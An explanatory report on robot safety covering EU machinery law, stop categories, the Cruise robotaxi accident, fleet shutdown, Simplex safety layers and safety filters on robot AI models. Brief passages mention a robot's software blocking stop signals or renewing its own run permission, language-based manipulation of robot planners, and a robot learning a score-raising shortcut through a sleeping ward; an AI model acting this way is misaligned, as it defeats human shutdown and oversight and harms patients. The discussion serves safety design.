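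The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and manufacturers work under the 2006 directive until then. Some summaries give the date as 14 January, but a table by IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, shows the official correction.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally applied its detailed duties for high-risk systems to AI safety components in machinery. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, instead requires the European Commission to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act where they cover the relevant requirements.

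According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the change is partly meant to spare manufacturers from assessing an AI component under one law and the whole machine under another. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, trade unionists object that the change leaves workers without equivalent AI-specific protection for two years. They give the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a person, with no record of why.

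Moving machinery to another law caused only part of the gap in protection. The high-risk duties for AI built into products were not yet in force, and the same amendments postponed them to August 2028 for products that stayed under the AI Act. The unions' concern about what the new rules will contain is stronger, since nobody knows how fully the Commission will carry the duties over. Meanwhile, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply to a forklift with an AI brake as to any other forklift. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until harmonised standards appear, manufacturers must base risk assessments on current technical standards and consider the state of science.

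The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety function. An AI system now performs one if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance do not count. The hospital robot's person detector clearly performs a safety function under this test. The model that moves the arm apparently does not, although its mistakes could injure a patient. Regulators might still classify that model as high-risk on other grounds, but companies have a reason to describe their systems as conveniences because the test depends on the provider's stated purpose.

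### Whether the rules fit the new robots

Perlo and colleagues identify three main gaps in safety rules for robots that learn and act with a high degree of autonomy. There is no adequate process for certifying robots that can move freely through homes, schools and shops, and existing product-testing laboratories are used to checking things like materials and locks. There are few good tests of what such robots can do and how they fail. Rules on monitoring robots after sale are vague. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires that people be able to correct a machine at all times, but it is unclear whether this means intervening in its movements or sending it a software update.

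They also find a contradiction in how long data on safety decisions must be kept. The Machinery Regulation requires a year, and the AI Act requires at least six months. This is a minor problem, because a manufacturer that keeps the data for a year satisfies both.

Their most serious example is a requirement that a machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". For a welding robot, engineers can mark the space on the floor and write the task in one line. But a foundation-model robot is useful because people can give it tasks its makers never listed. If the manufacturer defines the task as "helping on the ward", the requirement excludes almost nothing. If it lists every permitted task, the robot loses much of its usefulness.

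Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while fewer covered cybersecurity, standards or social effects. Sárosi also found that researchers were slow to adopt key safety standards as the technology advanced. The counts show which subjects researchers have neglected, but they don't measure how dangerous humanoids are. Companies may be working on the neglected subjects privately, but outsiders can't check that work.

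There is a good case that existing rules can adapt. Engineers can apply the old order of work to a new robot without knowing how its software reaches decisions, because a short, weak arm is safer whatever program runs it. The rules are also updated. ISO 10218 has a new edition, and *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) describes how the Machinery Regulation covers robot autonomy and systems whose behaviour evolves. Article 45 of the Regulation (EUR-Lex) also lets authorities have a machine withdrawn or recalled if it proves dangerous, even if it meets every safety requirement.

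Timing weakens this case, because manufacturers can face a legal duty before anyone has agreed how to meet it, and recalls come only after a danger has appeared. In January 2026 machine builders asked for a delay to the Regulation's cybersecurity rules because the relevant standards were not expected until late that year (CECIMO, *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation*, 2026). Industry groups also asked to postpone independent assessment of AI systems until at least two years after official guidance on the subject was complete, which the trade union confederation ETUC opposed.

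Limits on speed, force and reach also don't prevent harm from gentle movements, such as when the arm hands a patient somebody else's drugs.

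## Stopping a machine safely

A nurse who sees a robot's arm holding out the wrong drugs can press the stop button. Depending on how the engineers designed the stop, the motors may lose power at once, brake the arm before losing power, or hold it where it is. Each method can injure a person in some situations.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The first two columns below are based on *Stop Categories*, a short guide from the robot maker Universal Robots.

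| Category | What happens | When it is right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | The controls themselves may be faulty | The machine may coast, fall or drop what it is holding |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then lose power | The machine is fast or heavy and its controls still work | A fault in the controls can spoil the braking |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine, then hold it still under power | The machine only needs to pause, for example while a patient walks past | A later fault could make it move again |

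Cutting a machine's power at once, known as a category 0 stop, can make it travel further than braking it with its motors. Suppose a hospital robot rolls at 1.5 metres per second and has no brakes except its motors. If friction slows it by 0.5 metres per second squared, it coasts for 2.25 metres after the power is cut. If the motors slow it four times as quickly as friction would, it stops in 0.56 metres. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area until it has finished coasting. On a ramp the robot might not stop at all, which is why many machines have spring-loaded brakes that clamp shut when the power goes off.

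A Category 1 stop limits the damage that faulty controls can do. In the industrial robot controller described in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the motors brake the arm and the power goes off after about one second. If a fault makes the arm speed up instead, the motors can drive it for only about a second, but it could still hit somebody in that time.

A category 2 stop does not cut the power. *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor maker wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but rules out category 2. Yet a gripper that loses power may drop a glass bottle on the patient below. Engineers can avoid this by cutting power to the wheels and the arm's joints while the gripper keeps its hold. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* leaves the choice of category to each machine's risk assessment.

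### What counts as a safe state

Some machines are dangerous without power, so a good stop has to bring them to a safe state first.

| Machine | If the motors lose power | Safe state | What it needs to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled hospital robot | It coasts or brakes | Standing with its brakes on, clear of lifts and fire doors | A few seconds of driving |
| Two-legged robot | It falls | Sitting, kneeling or lying down, with nobody underneath | Working legs and balance |
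| Drone with rotors | It drops | On clear ground with its rotors still | Power and a place to land |
| Driverless car | It stops wherever it happens to be | Parked away from traffic and railway tracks, with nobody under or against it | Steering, power and sensors |

A drone that loses power at 50 metres hits the ground about three seconds later at roughly 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance. A car that stops on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that drives on with a broken sensor.

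A machine needs more of its parts working to reach a better safe state. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, therefore graded the faults in its cars from 1 to 5, according to investigation reports that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator after the accident described below. A car with a grade 1 fault could work until the end of its shift. At grade 2 it finished its trip under stricter limits and returned to base, and at grade 3 it pulled over at the side of the road. At grade 4 a backup system slowed it gradually while steering it away from places such as junctions. A car with a grade 5 fault could only stop quickly in its lane, wherever it was.

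The industry calls the end point of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the risk may still be high.

The safe state can also depend on how far the machine has got with its task. If a hospital robot carrying heart drugs stops with its drawer open, anyone passing can take them, so it should close the drawer first unless a child's fingers are in it. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) recommends that engineers approve in advance a plan for stopping partway through each task. They can then withdraw the robot's permission to continue at random moments and check that it follows the plan.

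### Humanoid robots and falling

Some humanoid robots now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to a report in Mint from the 2026 Automate trade show in Chicago. If a 90 kg robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 700 joules. A wheeled robot of the same weight moving at 1.5 metres per second has about 100 joules of kinetic energy. Limiting a humanoid's motor speed does little to reduce the energy of a fall, because that energy comes from gravity.

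Makers say they know of no case in which a humanoid has seriously injured or killed anyone. This is weak evidence of safety, since humanoids are only starting to enter workplaces and some work behind barriers. In one car-parts factory, for example, robots from the American company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage. Elsewhere, one humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China.

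The German company Neura Robotics has designed its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1, to collapse in a controlled way. Its founder, David Reger, says that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, folds down. A 1.8-metre robot that falls at full length can hit somebody nearly two metres away, while one that folds lands close to where it stood. Folding would not protect a child holding the robot's leg, and a robot that loses all power may be unable to control how it folds.

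Dexmate, a California company, avoids the problem by putting its robot on wheels, with the battery and electronics low in the base. This makes the robot very stable, but a wheeled base is of little use on stairs.

In May 2025, ISO approved a project to write the safety standard ISO 25785-1. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, Carole Franklin of A3, an American automation trade association, told ZDNet Korea early in 2026. They found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, so the standard will cover any "dynamically stable" industrial mobile robot, meaning one that has to keep balancing to stay upright. That includes four-legged robots and some wheeled ones. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, 36 months after approval, which she called fast for a standard.

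Companies are unlikely to wait for the standard before they sell humanoids. The standard is for industrial robots, but some makers plan to put humanoids in homes, where the people nearby will include small children and nobody will have had safety training.

### The Cruise accident

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. The times below come from Exponent's analysis and Koopman's reconstruction.

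| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian starts to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, at the last moment when braking could have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software records a side impact |
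| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | Its software detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about six metres further on |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver in the robotaxi's place would probably have hit her too, but wrote that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving any further.

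The second movement came from a rule meant to make collisions safer. Cruise's software chose how the car responded to a crash based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred, and how severe it seemed. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a side collision, which the software rated as less severe, the car would pull over in the outermost lane to avoid blocking traffic or being hit by another vehicle.

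The software responded incorrectly because it got the pedestrian's position wrong. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. It also failed to classify her consistently as a pedestrian, but this did not affect its response, because the rule treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person.

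A second error then set the car moving. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the rule, but the software's map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software searched for a better place to stop. If either the map or the pedestrian's estimated position had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

The car stopped the second time because her body was holding back one of its wheels, and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a fault in the car. The software never detected that somebody was underneath, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. Without the difference in wheel speeds, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

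Exponent found no broken sensor, computer or brake, and no software fault that contributed. Koopman concludes that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath. He thinks the car should have waited briefly for remote staff, who connected within five seconds, but it waited only a twentieth of a second. He suggests that public anger over robotaxis blocking streets may have encouraged a design that gets cars moving quickly.

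Waiting can also cause problems, as the San Francisco blackout showed, and a car hit on a railway crossing can't wait for a person's approval to move. A better rule would keep the car still until a person confirms that it may move, unless staying put is clearly more dangerous than moving. That person needs to be able to see underneath the car or have somebody at the scene look.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. By the arithmetic for failure-free hours, five million miles without such a collision would only have shown that they happened less often than about once every 1.7 million miles. Test driving was therefore unlikely to expose the flaw in the rule, but an analyst might have found it by asking when "pull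 over" would be a dangerous command.

### Buttons, remote signals and permission timers

People can stop a machine by pressing a button on it or by sending it a signal. A third method is a permission timer, which stops the machine after a short period unless somebody, or a system acting for them, renews its permission to run before the time is up.

| Mechanism | Who can trigger it | If the network fails | How somebody could misuse it |
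|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the machine | Anyone within reach | It still works | A thief could stop a robot to get at its drugs |
| Remote stop signal | Anyone with access to the control system | The signal does not arrive and the machine keeps going | An intruder could stop every machine at once, or jam the signal so that nobody can stop any |
| Permission timer | Whoever sends the renewals, by withholding them | The machine stops when its time runs out | An intruder could jam the renewals to stop the fleet, or forge them to keep it running |

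A stop button is more dependable than a remote signal or a timer, but nobody can press it on a drone in flight or a machine in an empty corridor. A remote signal can stop those machines only while the link works. A timer can stop them when the link fails, but it also stops machines that were working properly.

Suppose the hospital's control room renews each robot's permission every 10 seconds, and a robot stops after 30 seconds without a renewal. If 1% of the messages get lost at random, the chance of losing three in a row is one in a million. The 200 robots receive about 1.7 million messages a day, so one or two robots will stop unnecessarily each day. Extending the limit to 60 seconds, or six lost messages, makes such stops extremely rare. But a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could then travel 90 metres after the control room withdraws permission, instead of 45.

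However, a single fault can cut off messages to many machines at once. When a wireless transmitter fails, every robot on the ward it serves stops receiving renewals, and they all stop within the same half-minute. A machine must therefore enter a safe state when its timer runs out, such as landing for a drone or moving clear of the fire door for a hospital robot.

Whoever sends the renewals also has a lot of power. If the supplier sends them, it could halt the hospital's deliveries over an unpaid bill, and if it went bankrupt, the robots would stop for good. The hospital can avoid this by sending the renewals itself, but then the supplier can't use the timer to stop robots it has found to be dangerous.

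The hospital would do best to have all three. The control room can stop the robot quickly with the remote signal and rely on the timer if the signal doesn't get through, and a nurse can press the button even when the network is down. None of them is reliable if the robot's software can block the signal or renew its own permission, which matters most for a machine that might act to avoid being stopped.

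### Stopping a whole fleet

Switching off a server can seriously disrupt the people who use it. Switching off a robot can also injure someone if the robot falls, and technicians may not know where the robot is. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research group on robot safety, argue that shutting down a fleet may require people to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes, which limits the speed of the shutdown. If 10,000 of a company's home robots stop responding to remote commands, 50 technicians who each visit eight homes a day will need 25 days to switch them all off.

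A permanent network link would make this much quicker. But as Alt and colleagues point out, it also creates security and privacy risks, since an intruder could use the link to control the robots or look through their cameras.

Cruise could stop its machines more easily than most robot makers will be able to, because it or General Motors owned every car. It could pause the fleet and install new software without contacting customers. Its recall covered 950 copies of the collision software, and the update would have kept the car stationary in the 2 October accident. More than 100 employees had learned about the dragging by the next morning, but the chief executive called it an "extremely rare event", and Cruise did not pause its driverless fleet until 26 October. Koopman thinks Cruise should have paused the fleet sooner.

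California's Department of Motor Vehicles also had the power to stop the cars, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying that Cruise had not told it about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted the video in three meetings and Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The fleet kept running for three weeks because of what people knew and decided, although the means to stop it were available throughout.

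Deciding to stop machines is harder when people depend on them. If the hospital halts all 200 robots at once, some will be carrying blood for an operation. The hospital could instead let those robots finish their deliveries, send the empty ones to a parking area, and call in porters to take over. This works only if it still employs enough porters and they know the routes. Twenty porters, each making four deliveries an hour, can replace 80 robot deliveries an hour, which may cover the urgent drugs but not the linen.

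A partial stop is often enough. If the arms are faulty, the hospital can disable them and let the robots keep driving, while nurses take the drugs out of the drawers by hand. Engineers have to build in this option beforehand, because if the fleet has only a single on-off command, the hospital must choose between running robots with dangerous arms and stopping deliveries.

If every command fails, the hospital can switch off the chargers. Robots that run for eight hours on a full battery will all have stopped by the end of a shift, though some may stop in a lift or across a fire door, and porters will have to push them out of the way.

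## Safety layers that do not depend on the machine's main software

A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second reaches a patient half a metre away in half a second, which is too fast for most nurses to notice the danger and press a stop button. Engineers therefore add a safety layer, a separate, simpler system that checks or overrides the main software's proposed actions. The layer has to sit between the main software and the motors, and the main software must have no way to switch it off or bypass it.

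### A simple controller behind a complex one

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes a widely used design called Simplex. A capable controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the machine while a monitor watches it. If the machine nears the boundary of safe operation, the monitor switches control to a simple controller that engineers have proved can keep the machine safe. Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

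The idea also works for ordinary software. A fast new program for sorting lists may contain mistakes, but a few lines of code can check whether its output is complete and in order. If it isn't, a slower program that has been proved correct sorts the list again, so the final list is always right. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as another example. It runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one based on the older 747's, which keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

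A robot's monitor has to step in before the robot hits anything, whereas a sorting program's monitor can check the list after it has been sorted. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed yet but which no controller can stop in time. The paper calls all the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet the "constraint set". The smaller "safe set" contains the states from which a given controller can keep the machine in the constraint set indefinitely. A Simplex monitor has to switch controllers before the machine leaves the safe set.

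Suppose a hospital robot drives towards a bed at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.56 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, it must also allow for the worst case, in which the main software accelerates until the next check. At 2 metres per second squared, the robot would cover another 0.16 metres, reach 1.7 metres per second and then need 0.72 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore take over when the bed is 0.88 metres away. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common technique, in which designers shrink the region of recoverable states by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long each time step lasts.

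The proof has to cover only the monitor and the simple controller, so it remains valid after any update to the main software that doesn't change the proof's assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues caution that such a layer should increase confidence in a machine, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

A safety layer can also back up a human controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The instructor had seen the danger in time but could not fly the student's aircraft.

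Simplex has two main weaknesses. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original design protects a machine only from faults in the complex controller, so a fault in the monitor or the simple controller can remove the protection. The design can also restrict the machine too much, because the complex controller may run only in states from which the simple one can certainly recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) address the second weakness by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and switching between them to suit the situation. The robot stayed safe when the team introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

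### How far a robot must stay from a person

A monitor that protects people needs to know how close a person may come before the robot has to stop. Engineers work this out by adding up how far the person and the robot could move before the robot is still:

gap = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + stopping distance

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, during which it travels 0.15 metres. The gap is then

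1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres

Engineers add margins to this gap for sensing error and for reach. If the scanner could misplace the person by 0.1 metres, and an outstretched hand could reach 0.1 metres past the point where the scanner first detects a body, the gap grows to 1.09 metres.

Most of the 0.89 metres comes from the person's movement, so the required gap depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. If a child runs at 3 metres per second, the required gap grows to 1.45 metres. Better brakes help mainly by giving the person less time to move. If the robot stopped in half the time and half the distance, the gap for a walking adult would fall to 0.58 metres.

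A robot that always keeps this distance cannot do tasks that involve contact, such as handing someone a cup. For these tasks, engineers have to let the robot come closer and instead limit its speed and force so that a collision cannot injure anyone.

### Control barrier functions

A separation distance gives the robot a single line at which to stop. A control barrier function instead slows the robot gradually as it approaches the limit. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, then require that

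rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant. The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly h may fall. If the robot starts in the safe region and always meets this condition, it never leaves.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still, so h is the distance between them minus 0.5 metres. As the robot approaches, h falls at the robot's approach speed, so that speed cannot exceed α × h. With α at 2 per second, the limits are as follows.

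| Distance to the person | h | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

A robot that starts 1.0 metre away and always moves at the highest permitted speed will be 0.57 metres away after one second. It keeps getting closer to 0.5 metres without ever reaching it.

The constant α has to suit the robot's braking ability. A robot at the speed limit has to slow down at α times its speed, which is 2 metres per second squared at a distance of 1.0 metre. The hospital robot's motors can just brake that hard. If engineers raised α to 3, the robot could approach at 1.5 metres per second from the same distance, but it would have to brake at 4.5 metres per second squared, more than twice what its motors can do.

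A safety filter checks every command from the main software against this condition and replaces any that fails with the closest permitted command. If the arm is 0.6 metres from a person and the main software commands it to move towards them at 0.5 metres per second and sideways at 0.3, the filter cuts the speed towards the person to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

Simplex replaces the main controller, whereas a filter only adjusts its commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests combining them, with small corrections for local problems and a full handover when the robot is close to a safety boundary or its assumptions have failed. In both cases, designers separate "capability" from "authority" by having a separate monitor determine whether the main software may keep control, however capable it is. Hobbs and colleagues say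 that barrier functions make smooth corrections that change commands as little as possible, but Jäger and colleagues list chattering, in which a controller switches rapidly back and forth, as one drawback of filters.

Sometimes no permitted command exists. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot 1.0 metre away, and the gap is allowed to shrink by at most 1.0 metre per second, the robot has to back away at 0.6 metres per second or faster. A robot with a bed behind it cannot do that, so its designers must decide in advance what it will do instead.

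### Filters on foundation-model robots

Several teams tested such filters on vision-language-action models in 2026. The three experiments below all used π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, but the test conditions were very different.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a real arm that had to put a sponge into a basket and close a drawer, with an obstacle blocking the direct path in every run. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a simulated arm near objects that were mostly moving, followed by a small trial with a real arm. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,600 simulated episodes among stationary obstacles, with a filter that protected the whole arm and anything it held.

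| Test | Runs with a collision, without → with the filter | Tasks completed, without → with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, sponge, 20 real runs each | 100% → 0% | 30% → 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, drawer, 20 real runs each | 100% → 0% | 45% → 5% |
| Agarwal, simulation | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Agarwal, 16 real runs each | 11 runs → 3 runs | 13 runs → 11 runs |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |

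The filters reduced collisions in every test. The collision rates are not directly comparable, partly because Agarwal's simulation counts a collision whenever an object moves more than a millimetre, while Wilkinson and colleagues exclude contacts that may be artefacts of the simulator.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the filter made the robot much worse at its tasks. The model was trained on recordings of people moving the arm directly to its goal. When the filter pushed the arm off that path, it reached positions the recordings did not cover, and the model's next commands were unreliable. Without the filter, the robot collided in every run where it finished the task, so the filter still raised the share of runs that were both successful and collision-free from zero to 5%. A second model, GR00T N1.5, performed better, with a 40% completion rate on both tasks with the filter on.

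The team then trained π0.5 on the same number of recordings but with more varied routes. With the filter on, the retrained model completed the sponge task in 65% of runs and the drawer task in 75%. Training on recordings in which the arm went around obstacles raised these figures to 75% and 90%. The retrained models still needed the filter, because without it they hit familiar obstacles in 20% to 35% of sponge runs and unfamiliar ones in 50% to 65%.

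Filters can also help a robot finish its task by preventing collisions that might knock over the object it needs. This is probably why the completion rate rose overall in Wilkinson and colleagues' tests. But it fell from 49.5% to 39.0% in the group of tasks that varied the object to pick up. In some of those failures, the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the model then kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

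In Agarwal's tests, the unfiltered arm collided in 46.0% of runs when the hazard moved 30 centimetres during the task. A filter that used only the hazard's starting position reduced this to 30.3%, and one that tracked the hazard by camera reduced it to 22.4%. Even with perfect information about the hazard's shape and movement, the rate was 18.4%, so better cameras would solve only part of the problem. The filter did not protect the elbow or upper arm, and it approximated how the other parts of the arm would move. When it found no safe command, it let the model's original command through. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stops the arm instead, which is the better choice next to a hospital bed.

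A safety filter needs to cover what the robot is carrying as well as the robot itself. When Wilkinson and colleagues stopped protecting the held object, the share of runs without a collision fell from 91.2% to 76.7%. A hospital robot whose filter covers only its arm could keep the arm clear of a patient but still hit them with a tray.

None of these tests comes close to showing that failures are as rare as standards require for industrial safeguards. Huang and colleagues' arm completed 240 filtered runs among familiar obstacles without a collision, which shows only that it probably collides in less than about 1.2% of runs under those conditions.

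### What geometry misses

These filters work with distances and shapes, which are often not enough to tell whether an action is dangerous. In Barez's example, the same movement can pour boiling water into a cup or onto a hand. Engineers could forbid the robot to tilt a kettle within half a metre of anybody's hand, but then it could never fill a cup that someone was holding, even with cold water. A useful rule has to account for what is in the kettle and where the liquid will land. Barez contrasts this with chatbots, where a rule against giving out a bomb recipe can apply to everyone who asks.

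One approach is to state the rule in words. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter to enforce instructions such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". A learned "critic" uses the camera images and the rule to score how likely a proposed action is to lead to a violation. If the critic rates the action as too risky, the filter tries several alternatives and picks the one closest to the original that the critic rates as safe.

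The team tested it in simulation on 50 scenes per task. The robot moved a block past the objects it had to avoid, wiped up dirt near them, or stacked three blocks in a set order.

| Task | Rule broken, without → with the filter | Task success, without → with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | 76% → 46% | 100% → 40% |
| Wiping | 84% → 72% | 62% → 6% |
| Stacking three blocks | 100% → 20% | 0% → 52% |

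The filter helped most with stacking, where the unfiltered robot always failed because it reached for the wrong block. In the other two tasks, the filter prevented some collisions but had serious drawbacks. Perception was not the only cause of collisions, since a version with the exact positions of all the objects still had collisions in 46% of the block-moving runs.

The filter did respond to the words of the rule. In a separate test in which the robot headed straight for an object, it touched allowed objects in 74% of runs and forbidden ones in 26%. When the objects were new to the filter, the robot touched forbidden ones in 52% of runs. The team states that the filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey the rule.

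It also tested whether general-purpose models that take images and text could recognise violations. Eleven models each classified 500 images, half of which showed that the robot had disturbed a forbidden object. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy, but it detected only 56.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless images. Two models detected no violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% of the violations but also flagged 64.4% of the harmless images.

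False alarms would matter even more in a hospital, where violations should be rare. If one image in 1,000 shows a violation, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 would raise about 85 false alarms for each violation it caught. It would also raise the alarm after the robot had disturbed the object, which is too late to prevent a spill of boiling water. Newer models may do better, but a safety layer also needs to predict harm before it happens.

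Rules stated in language can also be ambiguous. In one of the team's tests, the robot was instructed to grasp a cube of a certain colour, but the scene contained only cylinders. In 64% of runs, it grasped the cylinders of the correct colour in the right order. The user may have meant this, but if the object were a drug, the closest match could be a dangerous substitute.

### Whether safety can be separated from the AI model

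Barez argues that a robot should not rely on its AI model's reasoning to decide whether it is safe to swing a metal arm near somebody's face. He wants zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake that works when the AI fails. He argues this partly because robots that plan in human language can be manipulated through it, and researchers have used language to get robot models to produce dangerous plans.

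Instructions in words cannot override a speed limit enforced by a layer that does not accept them. Rules written inside the model are weaker in this respect, because the model has to interpret and follow them. A separate layer is also easier to prove safe than a foundation model. Barez makes his proposal in an opinion article and does not test it. However, the experiments with filters support a modest version of it, because the filters greatly reduced collisions without any change to the model.

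A safety layer also has to perceive the world correctly. Barez wants layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", but many filters use AI to detect things, and a filter cannot keep a robot arm away from a person it has not detected. In Agarwal's system, a vision-language model names the hazard at the start of each run. In six of 624 simulated runs, it used the wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object.

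Park and colleagues' filter depends even more on the main model. It uses the model's "attention", internal values that indicate which parts of an image the model is using, to identify the object the arm is reaching for, and treats everything else as an obstacle. The filter is fast, and with a moving obstacle it cut collisions from 84.5% to 29.0% in one group of tasks, although success on the longest tasks fell from 63.5% to 45.5%. But if the model mistakenly reaches for a patient's drip stand, the filter may take the stand as the target and stop protecting it.

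Designers can make a safety layer's perception more independent by giving it simpler sensors. A padded skin can stop the arm on contact without recognising what it touched. A laser scanner can stop the robot for any object within 0.89 metres without distinguishing a person from a curtain, though this causes some unnecessary stops. A filter that lets the arm touch a cup but not a hand has to tell them apart, which usually requires a neural network.

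Separate sensors are worth the expense because shared ones can fail together. If the main software and the safety layer use the same camera, neither can detect a person outside its view. Nvidia is developing a safety system for humanoids called Halos. According to Business Report, it combines the robot's own computers with external sensors so that one system can override another that has misread the situation. A camera on the ward ceiling could show a person hidden behind the robot's own arm.

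The objection about perception limits Barez's proposal but does not defeat it, because an imperfect detector can still prevent many injuries if it fails at different times from the main model. His kettle example is a bigger problem for the proposal. A no-entry zone for the arm does not keep the water out, and an emergency brake could stop the arm with the kettle still tilted.

Simple checks can guard against some dangers that depend on meaning. The hospital could put a barcode on every dose and a wristband on every patient. A small separate computer would then keep the drawer locked unless both matched the prescription, without needing to understand the nurse's request or recognise the patient's face. Barcodes cannot prevent scalds from spilled boiling water, so the hospital would do better to have its robots carry warm drinks in cups with lids.

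## Goals, rules and whether a machine accepts being switched off

A safety layer can keep a robot's arm away from a patient, but the main software still determines what the robot tries to achieve. If people have given the robot a poor goal or rule, it can do harm even when every sensor, motor and safeguard works as intended.

### Harm without malice

Suppose the hospital scores its robots by deliveries per hour and trains their software to raise the score. A robot can make ten deliveries an hour using the main corridor, or twelve using a short cut through a ward of sleeping patients. The score doesn't account for patients' sleep, so the software learns to take the short cut. The hospital can deduct points for driving through the ward at night, but the score still leaves out other things that people care about, such as whether anybody is there to receive the drugs.

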